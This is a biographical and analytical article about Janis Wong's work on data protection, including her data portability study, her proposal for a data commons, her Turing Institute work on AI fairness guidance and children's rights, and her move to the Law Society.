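# Janis Wong: career and research in data protection and AI governance

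## Her career, her supervisors and the law she studied

Janis Wong is a policy adviser on data and technology law at the Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors. She trained in law and then in computer science, and is known mainly for her doctoral thesis on how people could protect their personal data together instead of individually. In it she proposed a commons, a resource that the community using it governs under rules it helps to make. She won the Council of Europe's Stefano Rodotà Award for the thesis in 2023. Between her doctorate and her job at the Law Society, she worked on ethics and data governance at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

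### Degrees and posts

Wong holds degrees in law from the London School of Economics and in computer science from the University of St Andrews, according to the Open Data Institute's *Janis Wong*, a profile from one of her later jobs. St Andrews admitted her as a research student in September 2018, according to her thesis, *Co-creating Data Protection Solutions Through A Commons* (Wong, 2022). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that she set out to study, had begun to apply on 25 May that year. SACHI's *Janis Wong*, her research group's profile page, lists a paper on one of the GDPR's new rights for a workshop in Singapore on 8 October 2018, so she almost certainly began the work during her Master's degree.

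In 2020 and 2021, midway through her doctorate, she was a research fellow at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London non-profit that works on how people share and govern data. The title page of her thesis is dated February 2022, and she signed its declarations on 10 August 2022.

When the Council of Europe announced its award on 27 January 2023, it described her as a postdoctoral research associate at the Turing. She worked there in the ethics theme of the public policy programme. She then moved to the Law Society, apparently in August 2023. That month fits the other dates, but the only source for it is *Janis Wong*, an entry on The Org, a website of organisation charts, which is weak evidence for the exact month.

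At the Law Society she leads on policy for AI, data protection, cybersecurity and technology. She held the post when she gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on 17 December 2025, according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Her home page, *Janis Wong*, lists that evidence and still gives the Law Society as her employer.

### Two schools, two supervisors

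Wong wrote her thesis on data protection law, an unusual subject for a computer science department. Her funding came from the St Leonard's Interdisciplinary Scholarship, which St Leonard's College at St Andrews ran with the School of Computer Science and the School of Management. Tristan Henderson from computer science and Kirstie Ball from management supervised her.

Henderson had already advised Wong during her Master's, and she credits his encouragement for many of her research ventures. Ball told her at the start to choose a topic that "sets you on fire". According to the thesis's list of publications, Henderson is her only co-author on the two papers about moving one's data between services, from 2018 and 2019, and on the first paper about a data commons. Ball joined as a co-author in 2020, when the commons was developing from an idea into a framework with requirements and roles.

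Wong belonged to SACHI, a human-computer interaction research group at St Andrews, and to the Centre for Research into Information, Surveillance and Privacy (CRISP). She thanks both as her "academic homes". Dharini Balasubramaniam and Alison Powell examined her thesis. She writes that their questions made it more robust and more useful to readers outside her field.

Wong uses "we" throughout the thesis to acknowledge her collaborators. However, the thesis presents only work from papers on which she was first author, and she takes chief responsibility for designing those studies, running them and analysing the results.

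### The Stefano Rodotà Award

Wong won the thesis category of the 2023 Stefano Rodotà Data Protection Award, as the Council of Europe's *Congratulations to the winners of Stefano Rodotà Data Protection Award 2023* reports. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the committee for Convention 108, its international data protection treaty, gives the award each year. The award commemorates Rodotà, an Italian law professor and politician who championed data protection as a fundamental right. The committee's bureau, acting as jury, chose the 2023 winners from 31 applications. Wong presented her thesis and received her trophy at the committee's meeting in Strasbourg that June.

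The announcement summarises the thesis but does not give the jury's reasons. Under its rules, the award honours "innovative and original" academic research, and a jury of data protection specialists evidently thought that the thesis qualified. The prize is not evidence of whether a data commons would work at scale. The University of St Andrews' *International award for thesis* (2023) comments that it was odd for a St Andrews student to win an international law award when the university has no law school.

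### What the law requires when a university records a tutorial

Understanding Wong's research requires some knowledge of the GDPR, which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit. Much of her work concerned universities, and one of her cases is a good introduction to the law. In it, a hypothetical British university holds a politics tutorial on Microsoft Teams and records it so that absent students can watch it later.

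The recording contains a student's face, her voice, her name on the screen and whatever she said about the government. All of this is personal data because it relates to an identifiable living person. She and the tutor are both data subjects. The university is the data controller because it decides why and how to make the recording. Microsoft is a data processor as long as it only stores and transmits the video on the university's instructions.

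The distinction between controllers and processors can be unclear. Wong gives the example of Microsoft's Productivity Score, which tracked how long and how actively people used software including Teams. Institutions could at first link the figures to individual usernames, and Microsoft removed the names only after privacy complaints. A company that uses such data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties.

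Before it presses record, the university needs a lawful basis, which is a reason that the law accepts for using personal data. The GDPR lists six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with her
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's life
- a task in the public interest
- the controller's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests outweigh them

The UK Parliament added a seventh lawful basis in 2025 for a short list of purposes such as preventing crime. For ordinary teaching, a British university would usually rely on the public interest task. Consent counts only if the student can refuse freely, so although it looks more respectful, it may not be valid for a student who feels unable to refuse because she worries about her marks or about missing the class. Political opinions expressed in the politics tutorial are special category data, as is information about health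 and religion, so the university must meet an extra condition before it can use them.

The student then has the right to be told what the university is recording and why. She can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected, object to the recording, and in some circumstances have it erased or its use restricted. She can also ask for data she provided in a form that she can take elsewhere, which is the right to data portability. She is protected from decisions about her made by a computer alone, if they have serious effects. The university has a month to answer a request, or up to three if the request is complex, and it normally cannot charge.

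What these rights allow her to do depends on the university's lawful basis for using her data. If the university relied on her consent, she can withdraw it, and the university must then usually delete her data on request. If it relied on its public task, she can only object, and the university may keep using the data if it shows compelling grounds. The right to data portability applies only where the basis is consent or a contract, so she would not ordinarily have it. A student who wants to use her rights therefore first has to find out which basis the university chose.

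The right of access can still be powerful. Wong describes a student who used it to see what exam-monitoring software had recorded about them. The file was full of false alarms, many for noise in the room or for looking away from the page. There were more when staff had turned up the software's sensitivity.

### Who enforces it

If the university refuses a request, the student can complain to its data protection officer and then to the regulator. In the UK the regulator has been the Information Commissioner's Office, though a 2025 law transfers its functions to a new Information Commission. The student can also go to court. The regulator can order changes and impose fines, which under the GDPR can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover for the largest firms.

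Wong is sceptical about how well this works against large technology companies. A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main establishment. For Facebook and Google, that country is often Ireland, which has an interest in keeping them there. She reports that the Irish government gave its regulator only 27% of the budget increase it requested, and that a $36 million fine on Facebook equalled a little over two and a half hours of the company's revenue.

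From this she concludes that even the maximum fine is too small to change what such companies do, but her own figures don't support this. Revenue at that rate comes to roughly $120 billion a year, so the maximum fine of 4% would be nearly $5 billion, more than a hundred times what Facebook paid. The problem she documents is that the regulator used little of its power, and that can change. In May 2023, after she had finished the thesis, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion.

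Her other criticism is stronger, and it applies to universities as much as to technology companies. In the tutorial example, nearly every step falls to the student. She has to know that the rights exist, work out which ones apply, write the request and chase an answer from the institution that teaches and marks her. Wong calls this shift of the burden from controllers to individuals responsibilisation. Larger fines would do little about the imbalance of power between students and their universities. In *Online learning as a commons* (2023), Wong, Racine and colleagues argue that the GDPR may not be enough to remove it.

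### The Open Data Institute report

Wong was able to raise the problem with universities directly during her ODI fellowship. She and the planning solicitor Sue Chadwick were the pilot group for the institute's revived fellowship programme. Olivier Thereaux, then the ODI's head of research and development, supported Wong's work together with Milly Zimeta, its head of public policy. In *Meet the 2020 ODI Research Fellows*, Thereaux explained that her subject was pressing because the pandemic had led many universities to begin the academic year entirely online and adapt their data policies at short notice, and the sector had no common policy on online learning, lecture recording or teaching platforms. Wong planned a framework of data rights that would protect students and staff while still letting universities teach well online.

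Wong's resulting report, *Data Governance for Online Learning* (2021), sets out who the parties to online learning are and what each is responsible for, and maps how data flows between them. The mapping matters because universities hold several kinds of data that used to be easier to keep apart. A recorded seminar is teaching material, but it may also serve as an attendance record, and the platform that carries it collects its own data. Wong advised university managers to govern all of this as a whole, including research data, administrative records, archives and whatever outside platforms process. In her view, managers choosing a platform should weigh a better experience for users against the risk that another company will collect large amounts of data about them. She also advised managers to respond to the concerns of students and staff, the largest groups affected.

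This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because a university that accepts all of it still has to decide how much data collection is too much, and who gets to say so. The report's second aim is to find new ways of getting value from the data that online teaching produces. The two aims can conflict, since deleting a recording after a week protects the student but prevents anyone from using it to analyse how students learn. In her thesis a year later, Wong similarly complained that existing schemes for looking after data on other people's behalf may concentrate on sharing data and increasing its value, and neglect what happens to people when something goes wrong.

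The report was written for university management and left the decisions to them. For her thesis, she built a tool that let students vote on whether a tutorial should be recorded.

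## Doctoral research: data portability and the data commons

St Andrews awarded Wong her doctorate on 29 November 2022. In her thesis, she argues for protecting personal data collectively. She observes that data protection law relies on people to use the rights it gives them, but that most people lack the knowledge to do so and have little power over the organisations that hold their data. Existing schemes for looking after data on people's behalf may leave them out of the decisions. She concludes that a commons, where people pool their knowledge and work out protective measures together, could serve them better.

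Wong tested the use of rights on a fairly large scale, but her evidence for the commons is limited to nine interviews and a study of 34 students.

### 230 requests for one person's data

Under the GDPR, people must write to a controller to use their rights of access and portability, but controllers must build data protection into their systems whether or not anyone complains, and regulators can open investigations themselves. In 2018, little was known about how controllers would answer requests under the newest right, data portability. Wong's Singapore workshop paper with Henderson was about using this right. *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (Wong and Henderson, 2019) describes what happened when Wong sent 230 requests to organisations that held data about her.

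A Python program emailed the requests from the day the GDPR began to apply, and the study closed on 26 August 2018. The organisations included publishers, software companies, clothes shops and charities. Regulators had published no model letter for portability, so Wong and Henderson adapted one for access requests. They sent a reminder after three weeks, and told each organisation that the request was for research only after it had finished responding.

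Wong and Henderson counted 172 of the requests, or 74.8%, as completed. Another 25 organisations replied at first and then stopped, and 33 never replied. The 172 apparently include 32 organisations that said they held only Wong's email address and their correspondence with her, so about 140, or 61% of those she asked, sent her data. The completed requests did not necessarily comply with the law, because Wong and Henderson counted replies in any file format. They examined the formats but not whether the data was complete.

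The process also took work on her part. Nineteen of the contact addresses did not work, and 88 organisations asked for more personal information to check who she was. One said it held no data and then found some a month later. Another caused a data breach by sending her other people's data in response to her request.

Article 20 of the GDPR requires organisations to provide personal data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". Many organisations sent spreadsheets or similar tables, but Wong also received screenshots and audio files. A bank sent scans of printed tables, and a beauty company sent scans of screenshots of its own software. Wong and Henderson assessed 20 formats and judged only eight clearly compliant. These included CSV, JSON and XML, which a program can read field by field.

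Wong and Henderson blame much of the confusion on the GDPR's "technological neutrality". Its drafters avoided naming particular technologies so that the law would not become outdated, but nobody can make data portable without choosing a file format. The UK regulator suggested CSV, yet a CSV file without column headings may be of little use to another service. A program may also be unable to interpret an Excel workbook if related data is spread over several sheets. They therefore propose more technical definitions that would require enough labelling for a program to interpret the contents.

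That would help with the borderline formats, but it would not have helped with the bank's scans, which are not machine-readable by any sensible definition, or with the 33 organisations that never answered. Some organisations were unprepared. Four told Wong that hers was the first such request they had received.

For *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021), Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues made similar requests in 2020 to 182 online services, including many of Germany's most visited websites.

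| | 2018 requests | 2020 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 230 | 182 |
| Completed | 172 (74.8%) | 135 (74.2%) |
| Sent data, leaving out those that said they held none | about 140 of 198 (71%) | 132 of 179 (74%) |
| Median response time | 19 days | 4 days |
| Right format, on time and complete | not measured | 52 (28.6%) |

Services had become much faster but were hardly more likely to send anything. The samples differ, so the small rise from 71% to 74% means little. The last row shows that fewer than three in ten services passed when Syrmoudis and colleagues checked whether the files contained everything they had actively given a service, and whether the format and timing met the rules.

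They also checked whether 190 services let people import the file. None offered to import data that another service had exported under Article 20, and 146 had no import function at all. Even people who knew their rights perfectly would still face this problem. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to offer continuous, real-time portability, which neither study could test.

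### Why informed individuals still struggle

Most people would find the process harder than Wong did, since she had training in law and computer science and a program to send her emails. In her thesis she cites a finding that only 15% of EU citizens feel completely in control of their personal data. She also discusses software that helps people make requests, but argues that it leaves the burden on them. They must still find a tool, decide whether to trust it and often give it more data, and some tools charge for using a right that is free.

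Her best evidence that individual care is not enough is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app. The app also collected data about users' friends, and even someone who had read every privacy policy could not have stopped a friend from taking the quiz. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million profiles were affected. In New Zealand, ten people installed it and some 64,000 were affected.

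Wong contrasts this with care.data, a plan by NHS England to extract and link patients' medical records. Doctors' organisations criticised the plan, and the NHS abandoned it in 2016 after an official review of data security and consent. A similar scheme stalled in 2021 after doctors and privacy campaigners objected and more than 1.3 million people opted out. She concludes that people acting together can achieve things they could not achieve individually.

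I think the example supports a narrower conclusion, because the bodies that stopped care.data already had expertise and political influence, and patients did not have to govern anything jointly. One could equally conclude that the answer to responsibilisation, the shift of the burden onto individuals, is stricter duties for controllers and funding for stronger watchdogs. A commons might even add to the burden, since its members have to read, discuss and vote. Wong replies that members share the work of finding things out, so nobody has to understand everything alone. That is a good answer to their lack of knowledge, but it does less to address their lack of power.

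### What existing data stewardship leaves out

Several kinds of data stewardship already try to help. In a data trust, trustees look after data or data rights and must act in the interests of the beneficiaries. Members of a data cooperative own and run it together. Driver's Seat, an American example, helps gig drivers access the data their phones collect about their work. A data foundation puts independent stewards in charge of how organisations share data, and a data collaborative brings together organisations from different sectors to use private data for a public purpose.

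Wong objects that these models do not guarantee a continuing say to the people the data describes. Their founders may consult nobody when designing them. This objection fits foundations and collaboratives better than cooperatives, which she defines as being under their members' democratic control. Her separate complaint about cooperatives is that the group's aims may override a member's wishes and that privacy is often not the first priority.

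Another advantage she sees in a commons is that an existing institution could adopt one without a new legal structure. But nobody in an informal commons necessarily owes its members a legally enforceable duty, whereas the beneficiaries of a trust can sue a trustee who neglects them.

### From fisheries to personal data

Wong took the idea of a commons from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, which people can use up and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. She found communities in Nepal, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere that had managed these resources well for a long time, although many economists had assumed that users would ruin them unless the state or a private owner took charge.

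Ostrom identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share. They had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions. Most of the people under the rules could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and there was a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities respected the community's right to organise itself, and larger systems were organised in layers. Ostrom called governance by several partly independent decision-makers *polycentric*. Wong relies on this idea because students, universities, software companies and regulators all make decisions about the same data.

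Data does not fit this theory well. A fish that one boat catches is gone for the others, but any number of people can copy a recording without using it up. Economists call such a good nonrival, as Syrmoudis and colleagues note. The danger is therefore that someone will use the data to harm the person it describes, rather than overuse in Ostrom's sense.

A data commons also differs from a fishery in who holds the resource. Fishers can watch one another's boats and punish anyone who cheats. In the case of a tutorial recording, the university and its software supplier hold the data and can easily keep students out. The rules of a data commons would therefore mostly be made by people other than those they need to restrain.

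Wong partly gets round this by defining the shared resource broadly, to include both personal data used for a particular purpose and information about how organisations collect, use and manage that data. This information suits a commons well because one student's experience of making an access request is useful to the next, and neither loses anything when it is shared. Ostrom had extended her theory to shared knowledge in later work with Charlotte Hess. Existing data commons, such as those for genomic research, mostly aim to make data easier to share, whereas Wong's *data protection-focused data commons* is meant to protect the people the data describes.

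She developed the proposal in articles written with one or both of her supervisors: *Co-creating autonomy* (2020) and *Data protection for the common good*, a 2020 conference paper that appeared in a journal in 2022.

### Nine people who had built a commons

Wong interviewed nine experts from six European commons projects between March and November 2020 to find out whether the idea was practical. She chose projects concerned with cities or data, and interviewees in different roles, including software engineers, academics and policy staff. She asked how they had dealt with data protection problems, how to overcome the obstacles to a data commons, what they would do better, and whether a commons helps to protect personal data.

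Political and institutional problems came up most often. Wong coded 31 passages about them, compared with 17 about data protection and 15 about money, even though she had set out to ask about data protection. The projects had mostly treated data protection as a matter of giving people control over their data, and had done little to tell people about their legal rights or help them use those rights against data controllers.

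Some of the experts doubted their own results. One was not sure that the project's coordinators had achieved their goals, because the team had taken shortcuts to prepare a demonstration and left many privacy problems for later. Another said that over 60% of some 50,000 people surveyed had never been consulted before, so policy was based on the views of an unrepresentative few. A third had noticed that users either trust a project or don't, and "once they trust you, they give you everything", which is a concern for projects that aim to protect people by building trust.

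Wong concludes that a commons can be an appropriate way to protect data as long as its purpose is clear to the people in it. Her interviews show what tends to go wrong, but they are weaker evidence that a commons is the right choice, because she interviewed only people who had worked on one, and none of their projects had been built around data protection in her sense.

She used the interviews to draw up two sets of questions for anyone starting a commons. One adapts Ostrom's framework for analysing institutions, and covers the data, the community, its goals, its rules and the likely benefits and risks. The other is a simpler guide for policy-makers to choosing a problem, gathering information, building the commons and keeping it going. Both involve the people whose data is at stake from the beginning. These people should be able to state their preferences without knowing the law, get advice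 from experts and from one another, and change their minds later.

Wong imagines how this might work for activists who posted on Twitter during Hong Kong's 2014 democracy protests. An activist could let researchers keep posts that mention the "Umbrella Movement" but ask them to remove those that mention independence. Researchers who ignored a valid deletion request could lose access to the commons and its future data. This sanction resembles those Ostrom described, but it works only on people who want something from the commons. Wong says an activist's choices may override the platform's policies, but does not explain what would make Twitter comply when the law does not require it.

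### A vote on whether to record

For her practical test, Wong built her voting tool inside Microsoft Teams. Its help centre explained the university's policy, data protection law and students' rights, with email templates for exercising those rights. A short quiz included questions such as whether a student would avoid certain topics on a recording, and the result suggested how seriously to consider opting out. Students could raise questions and worries in an anonymous forum. They then voted anonymously on the recording, which would go ahead only if everyone agreed.

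Between April and October 2021, 34 students at UK universities tried the tool. Wong asked them to imagine a tutorial about research on social media, a subject likely to bring up personal information. She randomly assigned them to two groups, apparently of 17 each. One group had ten minutes to explore the whole tool and vote, while the control group had two minutes and only the voting panel. Both then answered questions about their choice, their privacy concerns and what they would avoid saying in a recorded class.

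The first survey gave some support to her claim that people lack knowledge. Half of the 34 students knew that their university had a policy on recording tutorials, and only eight had read it. They probably cared about privacy, since their median score on a scale of privacy concern was 46 out of 55.

Most students in both groups voted to record, several of them because recordings help disabled classmates. The groups differed most clearly in what they would avoid discussing. Students with the full tool named a median of three sensitive topics, such as health or political opinions, compared with six in the control group. Fourteen of the 17 agreed at least somewhat that they would use the commons to protect their data.

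Wong takes the difference in topics to mean that students who understood how the university handled their data felt more comfortable sharing it. She may be right, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance, and she reports no significance test for it. Greater comfort also doesn't mean better protection, because a student who talks more freely on a recording puts more information about herself at risk unless the safeguards she read about work.

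A bigger problem is that the experiment cannot separate the effect of a commons from the effect of information. One group had five times as long as the other and a good deal to read. A web page with the same explanations might have done just as well. Students' ratings lend this some support. Thirteen found the FAQs useful and 13 the information about university policy, but only nine found the vote useful and eight the forum, the two features that most made the tool a commons.

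One student's response was a good example of the forum working as Wong hoped. The student personally did not want the session recorded but said the anonymous posts were the most persuasive, because a recording would help people who were ill or had missed the class. But 28 of the 34 students took part alone and the other six in pairs, so the study could show little about how a class would settle a disagreement. This matters because the unanimity rule, which protects a reluctant student, also lets one person deny a recording to a classmate who needs it.

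Wong acknowledges many of the study's limits. She wanted to run it in groups but could not get enough students online at the same time. Of the 175 who completed the first survey, only 34 went on to the main study, and she accepts that these participants were probably more privacy-aware than most. Some said the study's description had already made them think about data protection. Twenty-six of the 34 were women, no staff took part, and the pandemic had made the circumstances of online teaching unusual.

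A mock tutorial with volunteers can show whether students understand a tool and like having it, but not what they would do with a real tutor present or whether they would still be using the forum by the end of term. Because there was no real recording, the study also could not test whether students would get one deleted or whether a university would comply with a vote.

The legal force of such a vote is doubtful, since a university would not usually rely on consent to record its teaching. In their 2023 article on the experiment, Wong and colleagues call for further research on moving away from consent as the lawful basis for recording tutorials. They report that over half of the students trusted universities and staff with their online learning data, but still recommend more openness about policies and rights. In her thesis, Wong concedes that a commons cannot challenge the wider economic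 systems that encourage organisations to collect so much data, and she leaves open who would pay to run one.

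## At the Alan Turing Institute: ethics guidance for public bodies and children's rights

In her thesis, Wong looked for ways to help people protect their own data. At the Alan Turing Institute, she worked mainly on what organisations should do before they use data or AI on anyone. In principle, this puts the burden back on the organisations, but most of what she and her colleagues produced for public bodies was non-binding guidance.

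### The Ethics Theme

The Turing set up its Public Policy Programme in May 2018 to help governments use data science and AI to improve public services. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu directed it. Wong worked in its Ethics Theme, which David Leslie led as director of ethics and responsible innovation research. Leslie had written the UK government's official guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, published in 2019. Wong's 2023 speaker biography for the Scottish AI Summit lists her fields as data protection, ethics and governance in health, education, justice and human rights. She returned to the subject of her thesis in *Data Practices and Data Stewardship* (2023), an article for *Interactions*, a magazine about human-computer interaction.

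It is unclear whether the programme still exists under its old name. The Ministry of Justice's *Principles to Practice* (2025) credits it with work launched that June, and Leslie still held his post in July. An undated staff list, AI Standards Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*, places one researcher in an "AI Governance & Regulatory Innovation team", which may reflect a reorganisation. The government has continued to consult the institute, including on the ethics framework for public servants published in December 2025, according to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025).

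### Checking a skin-diagnosis tool for fairness

In 2021 the UK's National AI Strategy called for an update to the 2019 guidance. Leslie's team responded with eight workbooks for civil servants, each using examples from public work such as transport or policing. Staff read about the main ideas, then do exercises together in a workshop.

Wong is one of 13 authors of *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), which takes its examples from healthcare. Her co-authors also thank her for peer-reviewing it but do not specify which parts she wrote. She is not an author of the introduction to the series, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024).

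The fairness workbook's minimum standard is that an AI system must not cause discrimination or harassment linked to characteristics such as race, sex or disability. The standard covers indirect discrimination, so a system that applies the same rule to everyone can still fail to meet it if the rule puts one group at a disadvantage.

One exercise concerns a hypothetical tool that helps GPs diagnose 20 common skin conditions. It analyses a photograph and the patient's history, and flags high-risk cases for referral to a specialist. The developers trained it on 30,000 cases that 25 dermatologists had diagnosed, and it performed equally well across ethnic groups. But when hospitals piloted it, clinicians reported that it often misdiagnosed patients with dark skin.

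The exercise is about choosing a measure of fairness, but the workbook's advice for other stages also applies to the tool. Before building it, the team would ask whether the people affected would accept its purpose. The team would also draw up a plan listing possible biases and what to do about each, and update the plan at every later stage.

The team would then examine the data. Even with thirty thousand cases, the tool can perform badly on dark skin if few of the photographs show it. The model also learns from the dermatologists' diagnoses, so it will reproduce any mistakes they tend to make. The team would record its judgements in a data factsheet, along with where the data came from and whether it is out of date.

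Testing has to compare results between groups, since a system can perform well on average but badly for one group. Leslie gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights the example of a system that is 80% accurate overall but 98% accurate for one group and 40% for another. The developers of the skin tool had compared ethnic groups, but people in the same ethnic category can have very different skin tones, and the tool worked better for Black patients with lighter skin than for those with darker skin. The developers therefore added more cases of dark skin and began to measure fairness by skin type.

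They still had to decide what equal performance meant. The workbook offers several definitions, including:

- *true positive rate parity*: the tool catches the same share of real high-risk cases in every group
- *equalised odds*: it also wrongly flags the same share of harmless cases in every group
- *positive predictive value parity*: a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group

These definitions can conflict. If the tool catches 90% of high-risk cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whatever the patient's skin tone, it satisfies equalised odds. If 100 out of 1,000 light-skinned patients have a high-risk condition, it produces 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag is right half the time. If only 20 out of 1,000 dark-skinned patients have one, it produces 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so fewer than one flag in six is right. Skin cancer is rarer in people with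 dark skin, so a real tool could easily have this problem.

The workbook leaves the choice to the team, which should explain it to the public in a plain-language "Fairness Position Statement". For this tool, catching high-risk cases equally well seems most important, because missing a cancer is usually worse than making an unnecessary referral. But unnecessary referrals also do harm when dermatologists are scarce, and reducing them was one reason for building the tool.

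GPs need training before they use the tool. Some may trust it too much and dismiss a suspicious mole because the tool didn't flag it, while others may ignore a correct warning because they distrust AI. Leslie and colleagues recommend teaching users some basic statistics and the tool's limitations, and showing the reasons for a result on screen. Once the tool is in use, the public body has to monitor its effects on different groups.

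The case is a good argument for pilots, but it also suggests that a team could fill in every form and still miss a problem. A team could choose ethnicity as its category in good faith, and in this case clinicians noticed the problem. The workbook's examples do not refer to specific public-sector projects, so they cannot show whether teams that use it build fairer systems.

This workbook is the clearest record of Wong's work on bias in healthcare. When she gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025, the committee's chair listed the subject among her earlier research but named no project. Leslie had told the committee that his team led the research behind *Equity in Medical Devices*, an independent review that covered AI-enabled devices. He did not say who was on the team, so Wong may have been involved, but her involvement is undocumented.

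### SAFE-D at the Ministry of Justice

The Ministry of Justice published its AI and Data Science Ethics Framework on 5 June 2025, after Wong had moved to the Law Society. The Turing Institute had produced the materials with the ministry's staff, originally for criminal justice. The materials credit the institute rather than individual researchers, so it is unclear what Wong contributed.

The framework's five principles form the acronym SAFE-D. The Ministry of Justice's *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025) explains them as follows.

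| Principle | What it means | What it asks of a project team |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | The system is safe, secure, robust and reliable, including long after the project ends | Involve users in finding safety problems, and set and communicate acceptable error rates |
| Accountability | People can find out how the team made its decisions and who is responsible | Name a contact, document every stage of the data's use, and plan for handovers |
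| Fairness | The system does not discriminate, and the team considers everyone whose rights or interests it may affect | Reduce bias, consult affected communities, and balance the interests of victims, defendants, prisoners, families and staff |
| Explainability | Users can understand how the system works | Consider simpler models where the risks are high, explain decisions without jargon, and train users |
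| Data Responsibility | The data is relevant, representative, accurate, up to date and lawfully handled | Check for biased human decisions in the data, decide who may see it, and follow data protection law |

A team identifies the principles that apply to its project and weighs their importance. It then works out what each one means in practice, revises its conclusions with the people affected, and acts on the result. The ministry supplies workshop exercises and questionnaires to help.

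The framework does not oblige teams to do any of this, although some of the laws it mentions are binding. The ministry calls SAFE-D "a set of principles rather than rules" and accepts that principles alone do not ensure ethical action. It tells teams to judge each principle's importance by how well it fits the project's goals. This seems backwards, because a team whose goal is to speed up decisions could conclude that explaining them matters less.

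### Guidance that binds nobody

The main objection to the workbooks and SAFE-D is that careful teams, which need voluntary guidance least, are the most likely to follow it. The barrister Louise Hooper, who gave evidence alongside Wong, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that public bodies were not properly using even the government's mandatory standard for recording their algorithmic tools. If they neglect a mandatory record, they are unlikely to take more trouble over a voluntary workbook. The solicitor Ravi Naik, who appeared with Leslie, said of data protection that rights are hollow "unless you can stand by" them.

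Leslie argues that much of the necessary law already exists. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the failure to enforce it was one of the scandals of recent years. The workbook includes a section by the Equality and Human Rights Commission on one such law, the Public Sector Equality Duty. Before adopting an AI tool, a public body in Great Britain must consider how it could affect people with protected characteristics such as race or disability, and it must monitor the effects afterwards. Leslie also told the committee that new legal requirements for transparency and accountability would be a practical next step, though Naik replied that accountability was much harder to achieve than Leslie had suggested.

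The equality duty does not tell the developers of a skin-diagnosis tool which groups to compare or which measure to use, and the fairness workbook helps them decide. Courts can enforce the duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

The defence is weaker for the parts of SAFE-D that go beyond the law. A team that never consults affected communities may break no rule, and nobody outside the ministry may find out. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI* reports Leslie as saying that the 2019 guidance is widely used, but wide use does not show that it changed any decisions.

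### What 140 children wanted from AI

Wong's other main subject at the Turing was children's rights. *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing* (Mahomed, Aitken and colleagues, 2023), which she wrote with four others, maps 13 international frameworks on children's rights, wellbeing and data-intensive technologies. She also worked on Exploring Children's Rights and AI, a project that asked children for their own views. The Turing ran it with Children's Parliament, a Scottish children's rights organisation, and the Scottish AI Alliance, which helps carry out Scotland's national AI strategy.

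Steph Wright, the alliance's head, thanks Wong and three Turing colleagues in the foreword to the final report, Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026), but does not say what Wong did. One of those colleagues, Morgan Briggs, co-led the Ethics Theme's work on children's rights, according to the Scottish AI Summit. The Turing funded the first stage, from June 2022 to March 2023, according to Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2023). The alliance funded the rest, most of which took place after Wong had left.

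The workshops involved 140 children aged 8 to 12. Of these, 116 took part in the main investigation, from four school classes in Glasgow, Edinburgh, Stirling and Shetland. The organisers first taught them about their rights and AI, which took longer than planned because the subject was complex. The children then discussed how AI affected them, in workshops and in activities with their teachers. A smaller group of "Investigators" from each school met online to compare findings and presented them at the Scottish AI Summit.

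In the second stage, each class studied one theme. It spent one day with an organisation that used AI, such as an NHS team developing diagnostic tools, and another making art about what it had learned. The Glasgow class made animations about safety and security, for example, and the Shetland class printed placards about what children should learn. The Investigators turned the results into 12 "calls to action", which they presented to Scottish Government officials and others in June 2024.

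The children wanted adults to consult them when designing AI or deciding how to use it. They wanted AI in the curriculum and training for their teachers. They thought AI should support teachers but not replace them, because teachers understand children's feelings. They also pointed out that AI might not understand how neurodivergent children learn.

The children's demands about data were close to Wong's own field. They wanted companies to collect or share children's data only when absolutely necessary, and to ask children before using it to train AI. The second demand goes beyond the UK's usual rules on consent. When an online service relies on consent to use the data of a child under 13, as all the children in the project were, it normally needs a parent's permission. Asking the children as well would give them a say, but they might agree to something they did not understand. The strict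 limit on collection would protect them even then.

Policymakers responded mainly on education. An official responsible for AI policy said the Scottish Government "fully supports" the calls to action. From August 2024, Children's Parliament helped a working group of academics and public bodies write a framework for teaching about AI in Scottish schools. Judy Robertson, a University of Edinburgh professor who worked on the draft, credits Children's Parliament with putting children's rights at its centre. In January 2026 the government was also finishing guidance for teachers that echoed the children's view that AI should support teaching, not replace it. It had not yet promised the children that AI would be part of the curriculum, which was still under review.

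Children's Parliament gives no example of a company that changed how it collects children's data. This is unsurprising because the Scottish Government has far more control over schools than over technology companies, and the UK Parliament is responsible for data protection law. The evidence of the project's influence comes from its own report, although the officials and academics quoted there say specifically what they changed.

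The project's organisers acknowledge two other limitations. All the workshops took place in mainstream schools, so they missed children in specialist schools and those educated at home. The organisers had also hoped to set up a permanent way for children to influence AI policy, but they spent the final stage on teaching materials instead, after finding that schools had few. The children had no guaranteed say once the project ended, the same weakness Wong had criticised in existing forms of data stewardship.

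## At the Law Society: evidence to Parliament on regulating AI

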